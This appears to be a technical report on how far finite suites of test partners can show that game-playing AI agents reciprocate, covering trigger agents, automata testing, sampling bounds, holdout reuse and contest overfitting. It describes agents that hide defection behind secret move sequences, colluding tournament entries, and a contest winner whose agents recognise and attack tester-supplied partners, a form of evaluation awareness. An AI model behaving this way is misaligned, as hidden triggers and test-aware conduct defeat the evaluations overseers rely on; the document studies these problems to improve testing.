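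If the tester never enters a certain combination, a lock with that combination gives the same results as a machine without the fault. With p possible inputs and n states, there are pⁿ⁻¹ combinations, and Peled and colleagues prove that testing time grows at least in proportion to this number. For two inputs and 21 states, the number is again 1,048,576. Testing for only one property therefore does not avoid the problem, even when the tester knows the maximum number of states.

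A perfect record in the suite does not show that an agent is reciprocal, even if the tester relaxes the standard to require reciprocation only after nearly all histories. Many trigger agents would meet this relaxed standard. But an agent would also have a perfect record if it played tit-for-tat only while its partner's moves matched the start of one of the 50 tested sequences, and defected for good after the first mismatch. That agent plays differently from tit-for-tat in more than 99% of possible 20-round games.

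### How likely is such a failure?

The argument shows that an agent can pass a suite and still fail to reciprocate elsewhere, but it doesn't show that this is likely. It applies to every agent whose inner workings the tester cannot see, including a genuine tit-for-tat program, so it gives no reason to suspect one agent more than another. Fields makes a similar point about Moore's theorem, which is that scientists can still build models from what they observe and use them to design further experiments, but cannot treat the observations as proof that a model is complete.

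Counting strategies also doesn't show how likely an agent is to depart from reciprocity. Nearly all the strategies that fit a 50-partner record depart from it somewhere, but that would make a departure likely only if someone had picked the agent at random from all of them. In that case, its move in each untested situation would be as unpredictable as a coin toss, and no test could help predict how it would treat a new partner.

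Real agents don't come about this way. A programmer who wants a reciprocator usually writes a short rule, and a trained network tends to respond similarly to similar histories. Both make an isolated exception less likely, but somebody could still have added one deliberately, or training could have rewarded one. To judge how likely an exception is, the tester needs to know how the agent was made.

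The risk also depends on the partner. A partner that tosses a coin for every move has a 1 in 64 chance of opening with C, D, D, C, D, C, but a partner that has learned the sequence can play it in every game.

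## What assumptions would make a finite suite sufficient?

If a tester knows that an agent is simple enough, four short games can establish how it will treat every possible partner. For example, "two tits for tat", the strategy that defects twice after each of its partner's defections, is a finite state machine with three states. Other strategies can match its record in any finite set of games, but a tester can choose four short games in which every other strategy that matches it needs more than three states. If the agent is known to have at most three states, matching the record in those games shows that it plays two tits for tat.

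### Four games for a three-state agent

The machine starts in state 1, where it cooperates. It defects in the other two states:

| State | Agent's move | Next state if partner cooperates | Next state if partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | D | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | D | 1 | 2 |

The tester sees moves but not states, so a defection could come from state 2 or state 3. To tell them apart, the tester needs a separating sequence, a series of partner moves that draws different responses from the two states. Here one cooperation is enough, because an agent in state 2 then defects again, while an agent in state 3 cooperates. Two agent moves with a partner's cooperation in between therefore identify the starting state: CC means state 1, DD means state 2 and DC means state 3.

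Lee and Yannakakis describe a method for machines that the tester can restart at will. Applied to this agent, it has three steps:

1. Find a short route to each state. The agent starts in state 1, a defection takes it to state 2, and a defection followed by a cooperation takes it to state 3.
2. For each state, restart the agent, play the route and then the separating sequence. If the three routes end in CC, DD and DC, the agent has three different states. Since it has at most three, the tester has found them all.
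3. For each state and each partner move, restart the agent, play the route, make the move, and play the separating sequence to see where the agent went.

Some of these games are just the beginnings of others, which leaves four:

| Partner's moves | Agent's moves, including its next one |
|---|---|
| C C | C C C |
| D D C | C D D D |
| D C C C | C D D C C |
| D C D C | C D D D D |

Any agent with at most three states that responds in this way plays two tits for tat in games of any length. The four games are therefore a complete test suite for agents with at most three states, meaning that they catch every such agent that departs from the intended strategy.

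For a machine with n states and p possible inputs, the total length of the method's tests grows at most in proportion to pn³. Lee and Yannakakis add that some machines need a test whose length is of that order.

The guarantee fails if the agent may have a fourth state. For example, an agent could play two tits for tat until both players cooperate in the same round, and always cooperate after that. This agent needs four states and passes all four games, but a partner could cooperate once and then defect for the rest of the game without retaliation.

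### What do extra states cost?

To catch this agent, the tester has to allow for machines with more states than the intended strategy. Simão, Petrenko and Yevtushenko (2009), in *Generating Reduced Tests for FSMs with Extra States*, explain what this requires. If the agent may have e extra states, a complete suite must play every sequence of e + 1 partner moves from each state of the intended strategy. With two possible moves per round:

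| Extra states allowed | Sequences from each state | Growth over no extra states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| 30 | about 2.15 billion | about 1.07 billion |

The hard case is again the combination lock, whose fault appears only after one particular sequence of inputs. In *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, Yannakakis describes the extra states as a lock attached to an otherwise correct machine. If a suite leaves out even one sequence, an agent could have that sequence as its combination, and the suite would miss the fault.

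The earlier trigger agent has nine states, seven more than tit-for-tat, and gives a tester only one chance per game to enter its six-move trigger. A complete suite would play all 256 eight-move sequences from each of tit-for-tat's two states. It would catch every faulty agent with up to nine states, including this one, even if the tester didn't know the trigger.

Whether a suite is practical to run depends on how fast the agent plays. For two tits for tat with 30 extra states, the standard methods need more than four billion games. A simple program playing a million games a second would finish in a little over an hour, while an agent that took one second per game would need more than a century. Simão and colleagues made suites up to 40% shorter by rearranging the sequences, but suite length still grows exponentially.

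The larger problem is justifying any limit on extra states. Vaandrager and Melse point out that a tester who cannot look inside a system usually has no sensible way to keep that limit small, because one additional yes-or-no variable can double the total number of states.

### Limiting distance instead of number

Vaandrager and Melse propose a different assumption about the fault domain, the class of machines that a tester is prepared to consider. They assume that every state can be reached by one of the routes from step 1 followed by at most k further inputs. This limits how far any state is from the ones those routes reach, but it doesn't directly limit the number of states.

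This class is much larger. If the intended strategy has n states and there are p possible inputs, it includes machines with up to

n + (1 + p + … + pᵏ⁻¹)(np − n + 1)

states. For two tits for tat and k = 10, that is 4,095 states, compared with 13 if the tester simply allows ten extra ones. Vaandrager and Melse's own example is a program that handles internet connections, with 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2, the class includes faulty versions with up to 9,309 states.

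Vaandrager and Melse prove that two established methods for generating suites, Wp and HSI, already cover the larger class. Three other methods do not always cover it, including the one that Simão and colleagues designed to shorten suites.

For a partner test, the assumption means that any odd behaviour must appear within k moves of ordinary play. A six-move trigger satisfies it with k = 6. An agent that reciprocates for 20 rounds and then always defects does not satisfy it with k = 10, because it reaches some of its states only after 20 rounds.

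Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often real faults fall inside their class. They cite experiments in which researchers planted bugs in software for a speed monitor and an airbag controller. Complete suites detected considerably more of the bugs than random testing, even when the faulty software lay outside the assumed class. A complete suite may therefore be worth running even when the tester doubts the assumption, though it then gives no guarantee.

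All these suites compare an agent with an intended strategy, and a trained agent often has none. Peled and colleagues' black-box checking doesn't need one. The tester builds a model of the agent from its play, checks whether the model reciprocates, and then uses a complete suite to check that the agent matches the model. If the two differ, the tester corrects the model and tries again. The final comparison still requires assuming a limit on the number of states the agent has.

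### Agents with short memories

A tester might instead assume that the agent remembers only the last k rounds. The agent may cooperate with a certain probability after each history it can remember. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4ᵏ such histories, and the tester has to estimate a probability for each.

The number of visits to a context that the tester needs follows from the usual formula for a proportion. In the worst case, a probability of ½, an estimate within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² visits, or about 385:

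| Rounds remembered | Contexts | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,540 |
| 2 | 16 | 6,160 |
| 3 | 64 | 24,640 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 394,240 |

The last row amounts to roughly 4,000 games of 100 rounds. Even that is an underestimate, because the 95% confidence applies to each estimate separately. With 1,024 estimates, about 50 could be off by more than 0.05. To be 95% confident that all of them are within 0.05, the tester would need around 1.7 million visits.

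These totals also assume that visits are spread evenly across contexts, which the tester can't ensure because it controls only the partner's moves. Suppose an agent defects in 1% of rounds whatever the history. If the agent remembers one round, the tester needs 770 visits in total to the two contexts that follow the agent's own defection, which takes about 77,000 rounds. If the agent remembers five rounds, the tester also needs visits to contexts that follow five of the agent's own defections in a row, which occur about once in ten billion rounds.

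Contexts this rare usually don't matter, but accidents such as the formatting errors mentioned earlier can produce them.

Testing is much easier if the agent responds only to its partner's last n moves, and not to its own moves. The partner can then produce every context, of which there are only 2ⁿ. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) study such strategies in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*. They call one a "partner strategy" if it is never the first to defect and if no co-player can earn more against it than by cooperating fully.

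Glynatsi and colleagues prove that the second condition can be checked against a short list of co-players rather than infinitely many, because a co-player gains nothing by using parts of the history that the strategy ignores. The list has 16 co-players for n = 2 and at most 256 for n = 3.

It is shorter still in the donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Write q(CD) for the chance that the agent cooperates after its partner has cooperated and then defected, and likewise for the other pairs of partner moves. For n = 2, a strategy is a partner strategy exactly when:

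- q(CC) = 1
- ½ [ q(CD) + q(DC) ] ≤ 1 − c/(2b)
- q(DD) ≤ 1 − c/b

The second condition comes from a partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting, and the third from one that always defects. These two scripted partners and one that always cooperates are enough to determine the agent's reciprocity with every possible partner.

Strategies that meet these conditions also forgive. After two cooperative moves, the agent's memory contains only cooperation, so it cooperates again. For agents of this kind, a small suite therefore comes close to establishing reciprocity in general, though no finite number of games can show that q(CC) is exactly 1. The conditions are also lenient, since if b is three times c, an agent can cooperate two-thirds of the time with a constant defector and still meet them.

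Real agents may not be of this kind. Grim trigger isn't, since it never forgets a defection. The five language models mentioned earlier apparently aren't either, since their next move depended more on their own last move than on their partner's. The list of two is also specific to the donation game, and there are more conditions to check with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

### Restarting an agent that does not change

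Each of the four games above begins with a restart. Without one, a tester who defects once against grim trigger will see only defection afterwards and can learn no more about its cooperative state. Tests without restarts assume that every state can be reached from every other. Grim trigger and any other agent that can be provoked into permanent defection violate this assumption.

Lee and Yannakakis report that if the restart sometimes fails, only randomised methods are known to produce a suite in reasonable time. These suites are longer, and they are complete with high probability but not with certainty. Using them still requires assuming that the machine stays the same throughout the test.

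An agent that keeps learning changes from one test to the next, because restarting the game does not erase what it learned from earlier partners. The tester can save a copy, switch off its learning and test that, but the result then covers only the copy, not a deployed version that goes on learning.

### Do trained agents meet the assumptions?

| | Few states | Short memory | Reliable restart | No change |
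|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen recurrent network | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Yes, if the tester can clear its internal state | Yes |
| Agent that keeps learning | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Only if the tester restores a saved copy | No |
| Language model with a long context | Not guaranteed | Only if someone limits the visible history | Yes, if nothing carries over between conversations | Until someone updates the model |

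A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and updates it after each input. The agents of Weis and colleagues use a network with 128 such numbers and can draw on the whole history of a 100-round game. If a computer stores each number in 32 bits, the network has up to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible internal states, or about 10¹²³³. This makes it a finite state machine, but the bound on its number of states is far too large to help a tester.

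Language models are limited too, because they can read only a certain number of tokens (words or parts of words) at once, called the context window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens is equivalent to a random process on roughly Tᴷ states. For GPT-3, a 2020 model, a table of the possible transitions between states would have about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries.

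Most of those states are gibberish that no user would type. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) makes this point and estimates the number of sensible contexts, which is smaller but still grows exponentially with the length of the context window. A tester can reduce the number much further by fixing the wording of the prompt so that only the moves vary. There are then 4⁹, or 262,144, possible histories before the last round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, though there can be more if partners can send messages.

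Whoever runs the model can also make the short-memory assumption true by showing the model only the last few rounds. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), a language model playing the Traveler's Dilemma reasoned about being punished in the next round when it saw two rounds of history. When it saw 80, it summarised the whole pattern of play and appealed to tit-for-tat.

The model kept cooperating in both cases, so its stated reasoning changed but its moves did not. That change is still a reason not to assume that results from two visible rounds will hold with 80. If the model will also see only two rounds when deployed, and nothing else in the prompt varies, the tester of a two-move game has only 16 contexts to cover.

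### Could trained networks be simpler than their worst case?

A defender of partner tests can reply that these huge numbers describe what a network could do, while training tends to produce something much simpler. There is good evidence that training can do this.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 units to report whether it had seen an odd or even number of ones. The task needs two states, the same number as tit-for-tat. During training, the network first treated every sequence as a separate case. Then its internal states began to merge, until they formed a small finite state machine. At that point the network, which had trained on sequences of up to ten symbols, became accurate on much longer ones as well. The researchers tested it on lengths of up to 10,000.

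In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) report a stricter test. They trained small networks to do arithmetic on a grid by imitating hand-written controllers. They also built faulty controllers that stop too early on longer numbers but match every case of the training length, so the training data could not rule them out. The faulty controllers need only 14 states for addition and 38 for multiplication, against 11 and 32 for the correct ones, and the larger networks had room to represent them. Even so, in five of six set-ups for each task, the networks passed tests on numbers hundreds of times longer than those in training.

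*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) presents a way to recover a small machine from a trained network. In 36 of 54 experiments on simple artificial languages, the method recovered exactly the rule that the network was supposed to learn. Another network, trained to recognise email addresses, scored perfectly on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples but accepted "25.net" as an address. The method found such errors within seconds, while random sampling found none in 400 seconds.

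An agent's simplicity also depends on how long it was trained. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, found that networks kept compressing their internal states after they had learned the task perfectly. Two agents with the same perfect record may therefore differ in simplicity.

To rely on the reply, a tester needs evidence about the particular agent. Neither the agent's record with partners nor a small machine that reproduces its sampled play can supply that evidence. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that fit a small controller to a network's recorded decisions as closely as possible. Such a controller may still differ from the network after histories outside the record. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) warns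 that even a network that generalises well on a simple language may not be a finite machine of the kind researchers try to extract.

Papazov and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They recovered small controllers from their networks, partly by examining the networks' internal states, and proved these controllers correct for inputs of any length. To extend the proof to the networks themselves, they had to assume that no further input would reveal a state or transition missing from the recovered controller. In their sampled runs, one controller stopped changing after 23 examples, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

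Evidence from arithmetic may not carry over to reciprocity either. In van Rossem and Saxe's account, a network merges two states only if the training data never require different outputs after them. An agent whose training partners never return to cooperation gets no data on how to respond to a partner that does. The agent could become very simple and still play grim trigger, which has two states, as tit-for-tat does.

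A small suite could catch that mistake if the limit on states were correct. Given good evidence that an agent has at most 12 states, a tester could establish whether it plays tit-for-tat by running 3,072 games of no more than 13 rounds each.

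## What can a sample of partners establish about partners not sampled?

A tester who picks an agent's partners at random can put an upper limit on how often the agent fails without knowing anything about its inner workings. The limit depends on how the tester drew the partners, not on how many states the agent has, so it holds for trigger agents as well as simple ones. It supports the population claim, which is about partners from a stated distribution, but not the general claim.

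### How many partners does a low failure rate require?

Suppose the tester draws N partners independently from a population, plays a fixed set of games with each, and records a pass or a failure for each partner. If the agent fails with a share p of the population, the chance of N passes in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

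p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If an agent reciprocates with all N sampled partners, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is close to 3/N once N is above 30 or so. An agent with a failure rate above the bound would get a clean record less than 5% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and credited it to Hanley.

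| Partners, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 51 | 5.7% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| about 30,000 | 0.01% |

The earlier example of a population claim was that an agent will reciprocate at least 95% of the time with a random entry from next year's tournament. Supporting that claim therefore takes 59 random entries with no failures. A suite of four partners could not rule out that the agent fails with half the population, even if the tester had drawn all four at random. With 51 partners, a single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 5.7% to 9.0%.

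Ruling out rare failures by sampling takes many trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) reports that certifying a one-in-a-billion failure rate takes roughly three billion clean runs. It also describes proving a program correct on most of its inputs and sampling only from the rest, which takes fewer runs. If a tester could prove that an agent reciprocates with 99% of a population, 299 clean draws from the remaining 1% would lower the bound on its overall failure rate to 1 in 10,000. The proof would need the kind of knowledge about the agent that complete test suites rely on.

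*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the value of a clean record by how much it should change the odds between two failure rates. By that method, a record of 51 partners with no failures reduces the odds of a 10% failure rate, relative to 5%, by a factor of about 16. It reduces the odds of a 1% rate, relative to 0.5%, by a factor of only 1.3. The record therefore provides almost no evidence about rare failures, though it is strong evidence about common ones.

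The bound also assumes that the tester runs the test only once. Suppose an agent fails with 5% of partners, and its designers keep making changes that don't affect this rate. If they test it up to ten times, each time with 59 new partners, there is a 39% chance that at least one test will show no failures.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for developers who want to fix failures as they find them. The method puts an upper bound on the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. Developers can check the bound after every test and stop once it is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, the method gave tighter bounds than a standard estimator. It suits failures that developers can patch separately. Retraining an agent to fix one failure may change how it treats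 other partners, so the tests it passed earlier may no longer show how it behaves.

### Do more games with the same partners help?

N is the number of partners, not the number of games. If a tester runs 50 games against each of 20 partners, N is 20 and the exact bound is 13.9%. Counting all 1,000 games as N would give a bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, which is too low. If the agent fails with one partner in ten, there is a 12% chance that a sample of 20 includes no such partner, and playing more games with the same 20 won't change this.

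*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the zero-failure formula to trained agents, with episodes as the unit of sampling. In a simulated robot task, about 45 episodes without a failure certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. This supports claims about future episodes of the same task, but to make a claim about new partners, the tester has to draw new partners.

Playing more games with each partner makes the verdict on that partner more reliable, but it doesn't increase the number of partners tested. If an agent fails in 2% of its games with some partner, the failure probably won't appear in a single game, but it has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50 games.

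A partner that tosses a coin for every move looks like an exception, because it plays a new sequence in each match. A hundred matches are then a hundred independent draws, but only from the sequences that coin-tossing produces. The chance that they set off a trigger agent, which reciprocates except after one particular sequence of partner moves, depends on the length of the trigger:

| Length of trigger | Chance that 100 matches set it off | Matches for a 95% chance |
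|---|---|---|
| 6 moves | 79% | about 190 |
| 10 moves | 9% | about 3,100 |
| 20 moves | 0.01% | about 3.1 million |

After 100 clean matches, the upper bound is 3.0%. This bound is correct for an agent with a ten-move trigger when its partners toss coins, since fewer than one in a thousand of them would play the trigger. The general claim is still false, because a partner that knew the ten moves could play them. If such partners made up 1% of a population, a random sample of 51 would miss them all 60% of the time.

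### What if the deployed agent meets a different mix of partners?

The bound applies only to the population the tester sampled. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) states that nobody can bound error on a different population without making assumptions. The simplest assumption is a limit on how much more common any partner becomes. If no partner is more than five times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate can be at most five times as high, so the 5.7% bound becomes 28.5%. The rate rises fivefold only if all the partners that expose failures become five times as common. To bound the deployment failure rate at 5.7% under this assumption, the tester would need to test about 260 partners and see no failures.

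No such multiple exists for a type of partner missing from the test. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives the example of a population with n equally common types and a second population with one extra type, which is infinitely more common there than in the first. A clean record doesn't show how the agent treats the extra type, so the tester has to assume that the agent always fails with it and add the type's whole share to the bound on the failure rate. If the missing type makes up 10% of deployment and no other partner becomes more common, a bound of 5.7% becomes 15.7%. If the others may also be up to five times as common, it becomes 38.5%.

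Adding a share can also help with partners that the test included but rarely drew. Suppose 2% of deployed partners are 50 times as common as they were in testing, and the rest are at most five times as common. Multiplying the whole test bound by 50 gives 285%, which is useless. Multiplying it by five and adding the 2% gives 30.5%. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* gives a general bound of this form, in which the cut-off can be chosen to make the total as low as possible.

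In practice, the hard part is defending the figure of five or 10%. Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where the test and deployment distributions differ, but the developer has to know how they differ. A tester who expects an agent to play in one tournament could learn this from past entries. Somebody who releases an agent among strangers often can't, and the mix of partners may change in response to the agent, as those that profit from it become more common.

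### Are hand-written partners independent draws?

Fifty-one partners written by one team are not 51 independent draws from the partners that other people would write, because the team's members have read the same papers and tend to think of the same tricks and overlook the same ones. The 13 scripts described earlier contained only ten different rules after the first round, and this count reflects only the overlap visible in the code.

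A random sample supports the bound even when many partners in the population are similar. If the population is a list of 500 tournament entries and half are variants of tit-for-tat, a random draw of 51 entries still supports the bound for that list. But if the tester wants to make a claim about entries by other teams, the sampling units are teams, and one team's suite is a sample of one. If the tester drew five teams at random and the agent failed with none of their partners, the tester could say with 95% confidence only that at most 45% of teams would write a suite that exposes a failure.

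Training partners automatically doesn't guarantee independence either. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that partners trained by one method learned similar behaviour even when their random seeds, settings and network architectures differed. A tester who counted each training run as an independent draw would get a bound that is too low for any wider population.

### What happens when designers reuse held-out partners?

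Even a random sample loses some of its value if the designers see the results, change the agent and test it on the same partners again. The formula assumes that the agent does not depend on which partners were sampled, but the changed agent partly does.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the danger with random data. They labeled 10,000 data points at random, so no rule could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. An analyst who used a second set of 10,000 points both to choose which variables to keep and to measure accuracy got a figure of over 63%.

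They also proved a limit on the damage. If designers have received k bits of feedback, they could have ended up with any of 2ᵏ different agents, so the chance of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. For a partner suite, the cost depends greatly on what the designers are told:

| What the designers learn about the same 51 partners | Upper bound after a clean record |
|---|---|
| Nothing before the only test | 5.7% |
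| Only "pass" or "fail" for the whole suite, over at most ten versions, stopping at the first pass | 9.9% |
| One full list of which partners exposed a failure, then a second test | 53% |

In the second row, the designers hear only "fail" until they stop, so there are only ten agents they could have submitted. In the third, there are 2⁵¹ possible lists of results by partner, and each could have led to a different agent. The 53% is a worst case, in which the designers can make use of any list they receive. Still, most people would ask for such a list after a failed test.

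Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, found a similar effect in language-model benchmarks that score several tasks. Their attack submits thousands of models and uses the feedback to construct a final one. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the final model ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data in an average of 49% of trials. When the leaderboard showed the task scores of every model that no earlier model had beaten on every task, the average was 95%. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

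There is evidence that repeated testing on the same examples often does not cause overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), AI agents developed models for eight machine-learning tasks, and did as well when told only whether each model beat the previous best as when shown its score. With 5,000 test examples and at most 50 submissions, this restriction limits the gap between measured and true accuracy to 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. With 51 partners instead of 5,000 examples, the same bound is 23.5 and 46.5 points. Reassuring results from large benchmarks therefore don't carry over to partner suites, which are about a hundred times smaller.

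Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy that restricts feedback in a similar way. Their algorithm compares the results on training and held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only that they are. Otherwise it releases a figure with random noise added, and after releasing a set number of these figures it stops answering. It too needs far more held-out cases than a typical suite has partners. For a partner test, the easiest solution is to draw new partners for the final round, or to generate them if the supply runs out.

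### Can a tester generate a population of partners?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a toolkit that does this for zero-shot coordination, in which an agent must work with unfamiliar partners without further training. Their main game is Overcooked, where two players share a kitchen and a reward for delivering soup.

They first define a range of reward functions. Each rewards delivering soup and adds bonuses or penalties for up to three other kinds of event, such as picking up a dish. They sample functions from this range and train one partner on each. Alongside every partner they train a best response, an agent that learns to earn as much as possible with that partner. This produces up to 194 candidates per kitchen layout.

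They choose 20 or 30 of them by counting how often each event occurs when the best responses play, then searching for the set of partners whose best responses differ most. They measure this difference by the determinant of a similarity matrix, which is zero if one best response's counts are a weighted sum of the others'. They compare best responses because two partners can behave differently and still call for the same behavior from the agent. They also include weaker versions of the selected partners from earlier in training. An agent's score with a partner is its reward divided by the best response's reward.

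To check the method, they had people play with agents trained by five different algorithms, and compared the ranking from those games with the rankings from three kinds of test partner. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order:

| Test partners | Coordination Ring layout | Counter Circuit layout |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by diversity of best responses | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Trained to imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
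| Trained by playing with themselves | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With five algorithms, 0.90 means that two neighbours in the ranking have swapped places. The result is encouraging, but it covers only two layouts, and a correct ranking of agents doesn't show how often any one of them fails. The zero-failure bound also no longer applies when partners are selected for diversity, because they are not a random sample of the candidates. A diverse suite is better for finding failures and a random one for estimating their rate, so a tester with enough candidates could use both.

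Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, used this procedure to test an agent that adapts to its partner by reading a record of their last five games. They then checked whether their results depended on the choice of partners, by repeating the test in one layout with two randomly chosen sets. The average rewards were:

| Agent | Diverse set | Random set 1 | Random set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
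| HSP | 41.1 | 46.5 | 36.1 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 36.6 | 38.1 |
| Behaviour cloning | 26.2 | 30.8 | 33.8 |

The paper's conclusion that relative performance is stable holds for behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded play and comes last every time. The other three agents finish in a different order with each set of partners, and HSP goes from first to third. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so the check doesn't establish that the order depends on the partners either. More tests of this kind would be welcome, since few studies report even one.

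### What carries over to social dilemmas?

The toolkit and the check both concern games in which the players share a reward, so a partner has no reason to exploit the agent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues keep the reward for delivering soup in every partner's training to prevent sabotage, and drop candidates that can't complete a delivery even when paired with their best response. This removes partners that nobody could work with in Overcooked, but a similar filter in the prisoner's dilemma would remove constant defectors, which the tester needs in order to see whether an agent withdraws cooperation.

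Always defecting is the best response to a partner that always cooperates, to one that always defects, and to one that defects once and then cooperates whatever happens. Selecting by best response would therefore group all three as near-duplicates, even though a reciprocator has to treat each of them differently. The score is also unsuitable for measuring reciprocity. Over ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates, tit-for-tat earns 30 of a possible 50 points and scores 0.6, while an agent that always defects scores 1.

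Replacing the best response with the response that the tester's definition of reciprocity requires fixes both problems. If the definition is tit-for-tat, the three partners require three different sequences of moves, so a search for diversity would tend to keep them all. Sampling partners from a published range of reward functions can be used to test reciprocity with little change, as long as the range includes rewards for taking advantage of the agent. The tester can then draw new partners for each test and say exactly which population the bound describes.

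## How do agents come to overfit a partner suite?

An agent overfits a partner suite when training or redesign raises its score on the suite more than it improves the agent's behaviour with other partners. This can happen because the agent trained on the test partners, because its designers tuned it using feedback from the test, or because they optimised a score that an agent can raise without reciprocating. Drawing new partners for each test stops designers from fitting an agent to particular partners, but they can still fit it to the score.

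The best evidence of overfitting comes from contests. Entrants have more reason than most researchers to maximize their scores, but a researcher who tries ten versions of an agent and keeps the highest-scoring one is selecting in the same way.

### Three ways to earn a misleading score

The simplest way for an agent to overfit a partner suite is to train against the partners in it. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against more than 170 opponents. All the trained strategies then won tournaments against the same opponents. This is good evidence that the training worked, but not of how the strategies would do against other opponents.

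Designers can tune an agent to partners they never see through its scores against them, as the statistics of reusing held-out partners show.

A designer can optimise an agent for a flawed score without any information about particular partners. Marginal Revolution's *Is tit-for-tat the best strategy in games?* (2004) describes a Southampton team that entered 60 programs in a prisoner's dilemma tournament. The programs recognised one another by their first five to ten moves, and then one of the pair played to lose so that the other could win repeatedly. They defected immediately against any other program. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*, confirm that such coordination makes a member of the team more likely to win. Keeping the other entries secret would have made no difference, since the Southampton programs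 treated all outsiders alike.

### The Melting Pot contest

Agents in the Melting Pot suite don't meet their test partners during training. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) explain that without held-out partners, researchers could mistake agents' overfitting to one another for progress. Their protocol lets researchers train agents however they like, except on the test set.

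A Melting Pot test places the agents being tested, called the focal population, with partners supplied by the tester, called the background population. They interact in a substrate, which is the physical world with its map, objects and rules. Agents can practise in the substrate without limit, but they meet the background population only in the test.

A scenario combines a substrate with a background population and fixes the number of focal and background players. In a resident scenario, focal players outnumber background players, as when one free-rider joins a focal group. In a visitor scenario, focal players are the minority and have to fit in, for example with a group that takes turns cleaning a river. Entrants don't know these numbers in advance, so their agents have to cope with both kinds of scenario.

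Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report on a contest held in 2023 with four substrates:

- In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, eight players collect resources that stand for cooperating or defecting, then interact in pairs.
- Clean Up is a seven-player version of the river-cleaning game described earlier.
- In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players with different tastes gain from agreeing on one colour of berry to plant.
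- In Territory: Rooms, nine players claim walls and can remove each other from the game.

The score was the focal players' average reward, scaled so that 1 matched the best of the organisers' baseline agents. The contest had three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
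| Final | All 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

During development, teams could read the background players' code and submit two entries a day. In the ten-day practice phase, they saw only their scores but could use them to change their agents. The 12 practice scenarios then counted towards the final result, so nearly a quarter of the final test was not new. Each team chose up to three earlier submissions for the final, and its best one counted.

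Eight teams beat the best baseline in the final, as many as in the earlier phases, so the leading entries scored well with partners they had never met. However, an agent that mistreats every stranger can score as well with new strangers as with those from earlier phases.

### How did the winning entry play?

The winning team in the Melting Pot Contest 2023 wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of training its agents. It improved the rules by watching how they performed in different scenarios. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes these rules in detail.

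In Territory: Rooms, each of the winner's agents starts by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence. If a neighbour doesn't do the same, the agent treats it as a background player. The agents then take over walls that are unclaimed or belong to background players. They also try to get any background player they can reach within range of the beam that removes players. This could be reasonable self-defence against the aggressors in some scenarios, but the rule doesn't check whether the background player has attacked anyone. (Since background players are the tester's partners, recognising them is a simple form of evaluation awareness.)

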